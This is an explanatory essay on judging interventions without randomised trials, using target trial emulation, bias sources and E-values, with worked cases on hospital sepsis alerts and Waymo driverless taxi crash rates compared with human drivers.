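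Hospital sepsis alerts, which monitor patients' records and warn staff when sepsis looks likely, are a useful example. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients tend to do better if they get antibiotics early. Many hospitals installed the alerts without a trial, but several research groups have run trials of similar ones, so we can compare evidence from trials with evidence from hospitals that didn't run them.

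### Writing down the trial first

In 2016 the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins proposed that analysts write the protocol of the randomised trial they would have liked to run, called the target trial, and then imitate it with existing data. Labrecque and Swanson wrote in *Target trial emulation* (2017) that observational researchers usually compare their results with those of trials but rarely mention trial design when describing their methods.

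For a sepsis alert, the protocol and its imitation might look like this:

| Part of the protocol | The trial | The imitation | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Adults admitted with a serious infection | Adults whose records contain any of a fixed list of infection codes | Including only patients with a sepsis diagnosis, which the alert makes more likely |
| What it compares | Hospitals assigned to have the alert or not | Hospitals that bought the alert and similar ones that hadn't | Ignoring why some hospitals bought it |
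| When follow-up starts | Admission | Admission | Starting when staff respond to the alert |
| Outcome | Death within 30 days | Death within 30 days, from a national register | Missing deaths after discharge |
| Analysis | Everyone in the assigned group | Everyone eligible, adjusted for age, illness and earlier trends | Counting only patients whose alerts staff acted on |

According to *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry*, if analysts can follow the protocol exactly, the only unavoidable difference from a trial is how patients came to get one option or the other. Often they can't follow it exactly. *Target trial emulation in oncology* found that cancer studies imitating real trials had reproduced only 228 of the trials' 568 eligibility criteria. Writing the protocol at least shows readers and the analysts themselves how much of it the analysts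 had to give up.

### How departures from the protocol create bias

Confounding comes from the lack of random assignment. A trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide found that it reduced heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 13%. Wang and Schneeweiss, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), imitated the trial with American insurance records. Before adjustment, patients who started the drug had a 43% lower rate of these events than the comparison group. After the analysts matched the groups on more than 100 characteristics, the difference shrank to 18%, so more than half of the apparent benefit had come from differences between the patients.

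The records that analysts use for matching are often poor. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, cites a New York medical centre where 36% of entries for smoking status were "unknown" and 55% of patients had an implausible history, such as being recorded as a current smoker and later as never having smoked. Other things that affect a doctor's choice, such as how frail a patient looks, are rarely recorded.

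Starting follow-up at the wrong time creates a different error, which matching cannot fix. Suppose that 1,000 patients trigger a sepsis alert and that responding to it does no good. In the first six hours, 100 of them die, before any doctor has responded. Doctors then respond to the alerts for half of the 900 survivors, and 50 patients in each half die later. An analyst who compares answered with unanswered alerts will find that 11% of the first group died (50 of 450) and 27% of the second (150 of 550, including the 100 early deaths), so responding will appear to cut deaths by more than half.

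Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because patients in the first group had to survive six hours to be included in it. Starting the count at six hours for everyone gives 11% in both groups. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found this bias in 57% of observational studies.

Timing can also make a system look more accurate than it is. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alert used in many American hospitals, reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, that figure fell to 53% when researchers used only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of the software's apparent accuracy came from data that already reflected doctors' suspicion of sepsis.

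Unequal reporting occurs when a system changes which events people record. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 100 patients and 20 die. An alert then leads staff to diagnose 50 milder cases as well, and two of those patients die. The death rate among sepsis patients falls from 20% to about 15%, even though no patient lived longer. Unequal reporting can also make a treatment look harmful. Vart describes a study in which people who started taking statins were 46% more likely to be diagnosed with dementia, perhaps because they were watching for side effects and went to a doctor sooner. Comparisons of vehicle crashes have the same problem if one kind of driver reports minor collisions and another doesn't.

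### Early and late adopters

Hospitals choose whether and when to buy an alert, and the first to buy may be well-run places where death rates are already falling. If so, anyone who simply compared death rates before and after would credit the alert with the whole improvement.

Analysts can reduce this error by comparing early adopters with hospitals that adopt later. Suppose, with invented figures, that deaths among infected patients fall from 12% to 9% at the early adopters and, over the same period, from 11% to 9.5% at hospitals that have not yet installed the alert. The early adopters improved by 3 percentage points and the others by 1.5, so the alert's estimated effect is a reduction of 1.5 percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Late adopters usually make a better comparison than hospitals that never buy the system, because late adopters also wanted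 it.

The calculation assumes that both groups would have improved at the same pace without the alert. Analysts can check whether the groups improved at the same pace in earlier years, but if a new medical director buys an alert in March and hires ten nurses in April, the method cannot separate their effects. A comparison group can also make an apparent benefit less certain. Deaths fell on the general medical wards of a Toronto hospital after it introduced CHARTwatch, software that warns staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* lists the study among those that also compared this change with the change on wards that had no alerts, and that comparison left the benefit unclear.

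### Outcomes the system could not affect

Another check is to look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. If deaths from hip fractures fall as much as deaths from infection after a hospital installs a sepsis alert, something other than the alert is probably responsible. Epidemiologists call the hip fracture deaths a negative control.

Hernán and his co-authors used this check well in a study of the Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine in Israel. They matched 596,618 vaccinated people with as many unvaccinated people. Because a vaccine takes time to work, any difference in infections during the first few days would have to come from differences between the people in the two groups. The groups had nearly the same infection rate for about 12 days, then diverged. The researchers estimated that two doses prevented 94% of symptomatic cases, compared with 95% in the original randomised trial.

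Passing the check doesn't prove that a result is right, because a negative control reveals only biases that affect both outcomes. If the sepsis alert makes doctors diagnose more mild infections, the resulting bias won't show up in deaths from hip fractures.

### How strong the result has to be

Analysts can never rule out a confounder they didn't measure, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be. In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a measure for this, the E-value. Suppose that some unrecorded characteristic is E times as common in one group as in the other, and also changes the risk of the outcome by a factor of E. The most it can distort the rate ratio is a factor of E²/(2E − 1). To explain away a rate ratio R below 1, the distortion must reach 1/R. Solving E²/(2E − 1) = 1/R gives:

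E = 1/R + √[(1/R)(1/R − 1)]

For a halving of harm (R = 0.5), E = 2 + √2, or about 3.4. An unmeasured confounder could explain the whole result only if it were associated with both the system and the outcome by a factor of about 3.4 each, beyond what the analysts had adjusted for. If one association is weaker than that, the other has to be stronger.

| Rate ratio | Reduction in harm | E-value |
|---|---|---|
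| 0.9 | 10% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 19.5 |

Analysts should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. A rate ratio of 0.5 with an interval from 0.3 to 0.8 has an E-value of 3.4, but the E-value for the 0.8 limit is only 1.8, so a much weaker confounder would be enough to make the result compatible with no effect.

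An E-value means little until someone compares it with real confounders. A value of 3.4 is large if the analysts have already adjusted for age and severity of illness, but ordinary if they haven't. A more serious limitation is that the E-value concerns only confounding and does not account for a wrong starting time or unequal reporting. In the invented example, the response to alerts was useless and no confounder was involved, yet the ratio was 0.41 and the E-value was a reassuring 4.3.

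In the British Medical Journal in 2007, Paul Glasziou, Iain Chalmers and two colleagues offered a cruder test for when a treatment's effect is so dramatic that nobody needs a randomized trial, as with insulin for diabetes. They suggested that bias alone will rarely produce a rate ratio of 10 or more (or 0.1 or less, if the treatment prevents the outcome). They added that even a few cases can be convincing if a condition that has been stable for years changes within minutes of treatment.

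The tenfold rule is a judgement drawn from examples, and it could still give the wrong answer if the data are bad enough. Even so, few AI systems will meet it. The 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes reported for Waymo's cars, for example, is only about a sevenfold effect.

### How often these studies agree with trials

Comparisons with past patients have a poor record. In 1982 Henry Sacks, Thomas Chalmers and Harry Smith collected studies of six treatments that researchers had tested both against past patients and in randomised trials. The treatment looked better than the alternative in 44 of the 56 studies that used past patients as the control group, but in only 10 of the 50 randomised trials. Treated patients did about equally well in both kinds of study, but the past patients did worse than the randomised control groups.

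Hospitals still evaluate AI by comparing patients treated before and after its introduction. *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* compares patients treated with the help of an alert between 2019 and 2024 with patients from 2011 to 2019. The share admitted to intensive care fell from 34.4% to 30.4%. The analysts adjusted for differences between the patients and for trends over time, but other changes at a hospital over those years may also have contributed to the fall.

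Hormone therapy after menopause is the most famous case in which such comparisons failed. In the Nurses' Health Study, which followed many thousands of American women, those taking hormones had about 40% less coronary heart disease than those who had never taken them. The Women's Health Initiative then randomised 16,608 women and reported in 2002 that oestrogen combined with progestin raised the rate of coronary heart disease by 29%. Vart attributes the error largely to timing. The earlier researchers started following women when they joined the study, often years after they began taking hormones. By then, women who had quit or had a heart attack soon after starting were no longer among the healthy current users.

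In 2008 Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' data as a series of imitation trials, each starting when some of the women began treatment. They estimated a 42% higher rate among those women in the first two years and little difference overall. These estimates were imprecise but compatible with the trial's results. The original result had an E-value of about 2.7, so a reader in 2000 might well have thought it safe from unmeasured confounding.

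In 2020, American doctors gave tens of thousands of COVID-19 patients plasma from people who had recovered. The national access programme had no untreated control group, so analysts compared patients who got plasma within three days of diagnosis with those who got it later. Within a week, 8.7% of the early group and 11.9% of the late group had died. The FDA authorised emergency use that August. Meanwhile, the British RECOVERY trial randomised 11,558 hospital patients in under eight months, and 24% of them died within 28 days whether or not they got plasma. A later trial found that plasma did keep some people out of hospital if they received it soon after their symptoms began. The American comparison had also suggested that early treatment helped, but it covered patients already in hospital, for whom RECOVERY found no reduction in deaths.

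These cases are notorious, so they can't show how often observational studies fail. Wang and Schneeweiss's team tried to measure that in the RCT-DUPLICATE project, which produced the liraglutide comparison. They imitated 32 drug trials and registered each plan before looking at outcomes.

| Measure of agreement | All 32 trials | 16 closest imitations | Other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
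| Same conclusion on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate within the trial's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The agreement is good, but the team had picked trials that looked possible to imitate, and classified the imitations as close or less close afterwards. Some of the failures would have misled a regulator. One trial of a diabetes drug found no effect on cardiovascular events, with a ratio of 1.00, while the database analysis gave 0.81 with a narrow interval of 0.76 to 0.86. A heart failure drug showed a 20% benefit in its trial but none in the database analysis.

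Differences in study design may explain more of these gaps than confounding does. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* (Heyard, Held and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 of the pairs and found that three such differences accounted for most of the disagreement beyond chance: treatment started in hospital, where the insurance data didn't record it; the trial made patients stop an earlier drug; or the drug worked slowly and ordinary patients stopped taking it too soon. In those cases, the database study and the trial were measuring different effects. This is partly reassuring, but with 29 pairs and ten possible explanations, a good fit is easy to find.

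A wider review by Wang, Tang and colleagues had less favorable results. It covered 106 pairs of a trial and a study imitating it, nearly all of them about drugs. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 closest imitations. On average, the imitations' estimates were neither higher nor lower than the trials', but 18 of the 106 found an effect less than 0.70 or more than 1.43 times that of the trial. Most of the researchers also knew the trial's result before they began, and only about a third of the studies had a public protocol, so some may have adjusted their methods until their results matched the trial's.

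A decision-maker judging an untested system has no trial result to use as a guide. Slides on RCT-DUPLICATE from Duke University (2022) stress that imitating a hypothetical trial is a fundamentally different task from copying a real one. The most relevant track record is therefore that of observational studies published *before* the corresponding trial. Wang, Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of 16 such comparisons, in which the observational studies exaggerated the treatments' effect on deaths by about 31% on average. The sample is small, but an error of that size would wipe out a sponsor's 20% reduction.

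### Sepsis alerts in practice

Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, studied four NHS trusts, each of which runs several English hospitals. Two had introduced a digital sepsis alert, one a paper checklist, and one electronic records without an alert. To avoid the problem of changing diagnoses, the researchers counted deaths among all patients with any of a broad list of infections. This precaution was justified, because recorded sepsis rose when the screening tools were introduced.

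In all three trusts that introduced a screening tool, the odds of dying in hospital within 30 days were 5% to 12% lower afterwards. The researchers then adjusted for existing trends and for the patients' age, illnesses and other characteristics.

| Trust | Screening tool | Odds ratio for death after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Paper checklist | 0.93 (0.82 to 1.05) |
| B | Digital alert | 0.96 (0.88 to 1.05) |
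| C | Digital alert | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.91) |

Only Trust C still showed a clear benefit. At Trust B, the odds of death had already been falling by about 4% a year, as expected when an improving hospital adopts a new system. At Trust C, they had been rising by about 2.5% a year. The method assumes that this rise would have continued, so if it would have stopped anyway, the result overstates the alert's benefit.

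The researchers also looked at patients with stomach bleeding, whom a sepsis alert shouldn't help, and found no fall in deaths, which supports the result at Trust C. More troubling, the odds of death at the fourth trust appeared to rise by 27% after it introduced electronic records. Honeyford and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes in how staff recorded diagnoses. Those changes seem to have affected the figures more than any of the alerts did.

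Deaths are uncommon enough here for the odds ratio to approximate a rate ratio, so the E-value for Trust C is about 1.7, or 1.4 at the end of the interval closer to no effect. Each extra year of age at that trust raised the odds of death by 4%, so 14 extra years would raise them by a factor of about 1.7. An unrecorded difference in how sick patients were could plausibly have an effect that large, but sicker patients would also have to be much more common before the alert than after it to explain the result.

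Little of this uncertainty reaches the public. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert*, an official summary of research on an alert in that region, reports a 14% relative reduction in hospital deaths among flagged patients and recommends the alert as a model for other trusts, but doesn't mention confounding.

The best-known American result comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which monitored about 590,000 patients at five hospitals. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. Because the software monitored every patient in that comparison, the result can suggest that a prompt response helps, but it doesn't show a hospital deciding whether to buy the system how patients would do without it. Doctors may also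 respond faster to straightforward cases, and those patients would do better anyway. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial, although it did not assign patients or hospitals to groups.

Two studies from 2026 had comparison groups without the software. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* found that deaths among patients flagged by an algorithm fell on the Lausanne wards that used it and not on the control wards. But sepsis coding also rose only on the wards with the AI. If closer attention led the algorithm to flag more mild cases, that could explain part of the fall in deaths. In Korea, *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports 22% fewer deaths among sepsis patients after adjustment. Yet among all patients with alerts, doctors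 stepped up antibiotics only 2.6 hours sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so it is not obvious how the alerts would have prevented those deaths.

The randomised evidence is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial in Thailand in which an alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. In another trial, with 598 patients, an alert combined with a message to a pharmacist cut the median wait from 3.0 hours to 2.3. But when researchers randomised the order in which four children's emergency departments could see an alert, the alert made no difference. A trial of 142 intensive-care patients in California found that deaths fell from 21% to 9%, but this probably overstates the benefit, because there were only about 22 deaths in the trial.

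The largest trial tested a much simpler system, a sepsis alert based on a short checklist of signs such as blood pressure and breathing rate, with no machine learning. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan to introduce the alert to hospital wards in random order. In results published in 2024, covering about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert.

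That is close to the estimate for Trust C and to the 19% reduction that *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found by pooling 18 studies, most of them non-randomised. So the observational researchers may have been about right on average, but they could not have told a hospital which alert works, or whether the one it was about to buy would do better than a checklist.

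### The dispute over moderate effects

Rory Collins, Louise Bowman, Martin Landray and Richard Peto argued in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2020 that observational studies can detect very large treatment effects, but that only randomisation is reliable for moderate ones. Most useful treatments change the risk of death by something like 10% to 25%, and the biases in observational data can easily be that large. A larger database makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Collins and his colleagues wanted governments to remove the bureaucracy that makes trials slow and expensive. Landray later helped lead RECOVERY, which showed how quickly a simple trial can run.

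Thomas Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had argued the opposite in the same journal in 2017. He said that trials often take years, leave out the patients who most need help, and miss rare or late effects, and that people can die while waiting for the results. He pointed to successes that came from other evidence, such as the advice to put babies to sleep on their backs, which greatly reduced sudden infant deaths. Hernán prefers a trial where one is feasible, but thinks that many notorious failures of observational research came from avoidable errors, such as choosing the wrong starting time, and that imitating a target trial prevents them.

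Vart accepts that the method prevents those errors but thinks "emulation" is too strong a word and would replace it with "approximation". Where a close imitation is impossible, Vart considers the chance of a valid conclusion no better than a coin flip. That is too harsh, since coin flips would have no correlation with the trial results, and the 16 looser imitations in RCT-DUPLICATE had a correlation of 0.53. However, that correlation is too weak to justify approving a dangerous machine.

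Specifying the size of the effect resolves much of the disagreement. Back-sleeping and the Pfizer vaccine both had large effects, which Collins and colleagues would expect an observational study to find. For a claimed reduction of 20%, their argument is the stronger one. The diabetes drug with no effect produced a database result of 0.81 despite careful work by experts, and a regulator could not have known that the result was false.

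Frieden's point about delay is strongest when a trial would take decades or nobody can run one. It is weaker for a sepsis alert, because a hospital that installs one ward by ward can randomize the order at almost no extra cost. If its managers choose the order themselves and later offer a before-and-after comparison as the best available evidence, they should have to explain why they didn't randomize it.

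## A worked case: driverless taxis

Nobody has randomly assigned trips or cities to driverless taxis, so the evidence about their safety comes from comparing crash records. Almost all of it concerns Waymo, which publishes how far its cars drive. Other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

### How many miles a fleet needs

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and human drivers average λ deaths per mile. If the fleet were exactly as deadly as human drivers, its chance of getting this far without a death would be e^(−λn). To say with 95% confidence that the fleet is no deadlier, an analyst needs that chance to be 5% or less, so:

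n = −ln(0.05)/λ = 2.996/λ

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, calculates that a driverless fleet would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A death along the way wouldn't prove that the fleet is dangerous, but it would increase the distance needed.

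| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show the fleet is no deadlier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Showing a modest improvement takes even longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that it was safer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 500 years to cover that distance.

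Larger improvements are much easier to detect. By a similar calculation, a fleet with half the human death rate would have roughly a four in five chance of showing the difference within 2 billion miles, the distance Koopman suggested. A fleet with a fifth of the human rate would probably need only about 580 million miles. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a fleet can show a difference in injury rates much sooner.

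### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
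| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo also reports crashes with bystanders separately. Its cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from human drivers over the same distance. They had nine with cyclists (65 expected) and eight with motorcyclists (43 expected).

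The figure for serious injuries comes from very few crashes. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about three instead of about 58. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. Earlier estimates were slightly lower. Waymo's researchers estimated a reduction of 85% after 56.7 million miles (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*), and Waymo reported 92% after 170 million.

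### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark combines police crash records with official estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven little, and counts only passenger vehicles. It then makes two adjustments.

One correction accounts for crashes that human drivers don't report. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so the police figure is divided by 0.68, which raises the injury benchmark by 47%. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The correction is a national average, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious-injury or airbag crashes, because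 nobody has a good estimate of how many go unreported.

The other adjustment is for location. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, so they average three. If a taxi fleet does three quarters of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is five, the average human drivers would have with that same split. Waymo does this calculation with small map squares instead of two districts. Its mileage data for human drivers are yearly totals, so it can't make the same adjustment for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

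Waymo also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash in 100. A driverless car that hits someone after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if an analyst compared its record with the human rate of crashes per mile. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so this mistake would nearly double the apparent risk of a driverless fleet.

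### An independent check by insurers' researchers

The most obvious objection to these figures is that Waymo produced them. Liu told Zipper that he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo disputed this, pointing out that anyone can download its crash list and its mileage by location. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper, quotes a defender of the data who agreed that the analysis would be more credible if someone else did it, but said that "no one else has picked up the baton".

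In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, published its own analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It began with 1,692 reports that driverless-car companies had sent to NHTSA about crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates and updates, the researchers had 977 separate incidents. They then excluded 239 that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris. They also dropped two with incomplete descriptions, which left 736.

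The companies had to report even the slightest contact, so most of these incidents would never appear in a human driver's record. The three researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and kept both groups. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of the 159 crashes, and in 64 of those 89 the car had no human driver.

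Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles in that time, compared with 222 billion for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
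| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. The Austin result means almost nothing, because with one crash fewer Waymo's rate there would have been 48% *lower* than the human rate. (The institute's own summary, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), rounds the difference to 4%.)

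San Francisco is more puzzling, because Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes there, 90%. Part of the explanation is that Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city itself, while IIHS's human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. Gaps in police records may also contribute. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human crashes recorded around San Francisco but only 29% of those around Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes near San Francisco are never recorded by police. Arizona also sets a lower damage threshold for reporting than California. In IIHS's figures, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is about 76% below that of human drivers.

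The result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to keep. Driverless Waymos had 372 of the 736 incidents, and if the researchers had kept them all, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. The two rates would be equal if the researchers had wrongly discarded 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they left out. That seems unlikely, because across all companies only 16% of the crashes they judged too minor showed any sign of police involvement. If they had kept that share of the discarded Waymo crashes, Waymo's rate would still have been about 44% below the human rate.

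The study is not fully independent of Waymo. It uses the company's mileage, and two of its three researchers had earlier worked with Waymo employees to write a checklist for such studies. But Waymo would have had to report about three times its true mileage for inflated figures alone to produce the 68% reduction.

Teoh and colleagues found an injury crash rate 81% below that of human drivers across all four cities combined, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. They used a different method, which did not correct for unreported crashes or adjust for neighbourhood.

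### Whether bias could explain the difference

Waymo's rate ratio for injury crashes is 0.18, which has an E-value of about 11. According to Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers in San Francisco have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. So a confounder as strong as the difference between those cities would be far too weak to explain the result.

IIHS's overall ratio of 0.32 has an E-value of 5.7, or 4.4 at the end of its confidence interval nearest to no effect. Its San Francisco result is much weaker, with an E-value of about 2.5, or only about 1.2 at the same end of a rough confidence interval, so an ordinary confounder could account for it.

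The injury figure (a 5.6-fold difference) and the IIHS figure (threefold) are both too small to be accepted without a trial under the tenfold rule that Glasziou and Chalmers proposed. The serious-injury figure is about nineteenfold, but it is based on only about three crashes, so the true difference could be less than sevenfold.

These tests don't detect unequal reporting. For ordinary injuries, unequal reporting probably makes Waymo look worse, because Waymo has to report any alleged injury. For serious injuries, it could make Waymo look better. Waymo asks for a police report only if its own first report to NHTSA described an injury as serious or fatal, and it counts the crash only if the police recorded someone as incapacitated or killed. The human benchmark includes every crash that police recorded that way. A Waymo crash that the company first described as moderate would therefore never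 be counted, even if the police thought it was serious. A crash whose police report hasn't arrived is listed as unknown.

Three missing crashes would double Waymo's serious-injury rate. Even then the reduction would be about 90%, and lowering it to 50% would take about 26 missing crashes. An auditor could settle the question by checking police reports for all of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes.

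A deliberately harsh comparison gives some idea of how much the choice of benchmark matters. Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 includes minor injuries not reported to the police, while IIHS's human rate of 1.49 includes only crashes in police records. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower, even though every known difference in reporting counts against it. The years and areas don't match exactly.

### Slow roads and empty cars

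Liu's objection that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on slow city streets damages the IIHS study more than Waymo's own study. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. About 20% of the human crashes, and none of the Waymo crashes, happened on roads with limits above 45 miles per hour. The researchers had no mileage figures by speed limit, so they could not adjust for this difference.

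Waymo's location adjustment deals with much of the problem by comparing drivers in the same neighbourhoods, but it can't distinguish a fast road from a quiet street beside it. Neither analysis covers freeways, which accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas IIHS studied, or snow, which is rare in these cities.

Koopman is right about empty taxis, and IIHS's data show how much they matter. Of the 64 Waymos that crashed, 31 were empty. Six of those 31 crashes caused an injury or might have, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people aboard. If all 64 cars had been occupied and had injured people as often as the occupied ones did, Waymo's injury rate would have been about 39% higher, reducing its advantage from 81% to about 74%. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large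 as its reduction in injury crashes.

The same data give some support to Liu's worry about seat belts, since at least one person was unbelted in five of the 33 occupied cars. The study has no comparable figure for passengers of human drivers.

### Remote staff and software updates

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights, and many Waymos stopped in the road, blocking major intersections. Cummings, who wants to know how much Waymo's remote staff do, thought they might have played a part. Waymo told Zipper that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance and found that it followed industry best practice. The journalist Junko Yoshida replied that outsiders still don't know how many remote workers there are per car, where they work, or how much delay the system allows.

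This makes the past record a poor guide to a larger fleet with fewer staff per car, though the record itself still stands because the crash figures already include the effect of any help the staff gave. In a power cut, hundreds of cars may also need help at once. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* points out that a car that blocks an ambulance can do serious harm without touching anyone. That harm won't appear in crash data.

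Software changes raise a similar problem, because the 271.3 million miles combine many releases. Liu questioned whether it makes sense to judge versions 1.0 to 3.0 as if they were one driver. Waymo replies that splitting the data would leave too little in each part, and that researchers who study automatic braking routinely combine several manufacturers' systems. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 82% at both 170 million and 271.3 million miles. Unless the benchmark changed much in between, the cars must have done about as well over the latest 100 million miles as before.

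Koopman's proposal to reset the odometer after a major update is more practical than it sounds, at least for injuries. If a new release were as good as the average so far, it would probably need only about 1.7 million miles to show that it had fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo's fleet was already driving more than 4 million miles a week at the time of the 170-million-mile update, so it could cover that distance in three days once every car had the release. To show the same for deaths, the fleet would need well over a year, even if nobody died. A regulator could therefore ask for injury figures by release, although they would reveal a bad release only after it had hurt people.

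### The average driver as comparator

Both analyses compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that this measures how people actually drive, not how well a person could drive. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Even so, it is hard to attribute such a large difference to bad drivers alone. A careful driver would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver to match Waymo's figure. Care can't prevent all of the average driver's crashes, because other people also drive into careful drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many of them involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Waymo's cars plausibly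 do better than a careful driver, but nobody has measured this.

A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re offers better evidence on whether the benefit comes from the cars being new, as a reader of Schneier's post suspected. In insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

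Waymo's cars could also be compared with professional drivers. The group Impact NYC claimed that they have a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. Miller (2026) calls the claim wrong. Waymo counts about three such crashes in 271.3 million miles, so the claim would be true only if New York's drivers had fewer than one per 90 million miles. American drivers average about one *death* per 80 million miles, so the group was probably counting crashes differently. Waymo says that no public source gives both crashes and mileage for professional drivers.

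### Growth in driving

Waymo argues that total crashes could rise only if its service increased all driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. The argument depends on its cars replacing miles people would have driven anyway. If they attract bus passengers instead, any growth adds crashes, because the bus still runs when one passenger takes a taxi.

Suppose a driverless taxi replaces a trip in someone's own car and drives one mile empty for each mile with a passenger, as Waymo's cars roughly do in California. Two miles of driverless travel then replace one mile of human driving. Total harm still falls by 64% under Waymo's ratio for injury crashes (2 × 0.18 = 0.36) and by 36% under IIHS's ratio for all crashes, but it rises by 30% under IIHS's San Francisco ratio (2 × 0.65 = 1.3).

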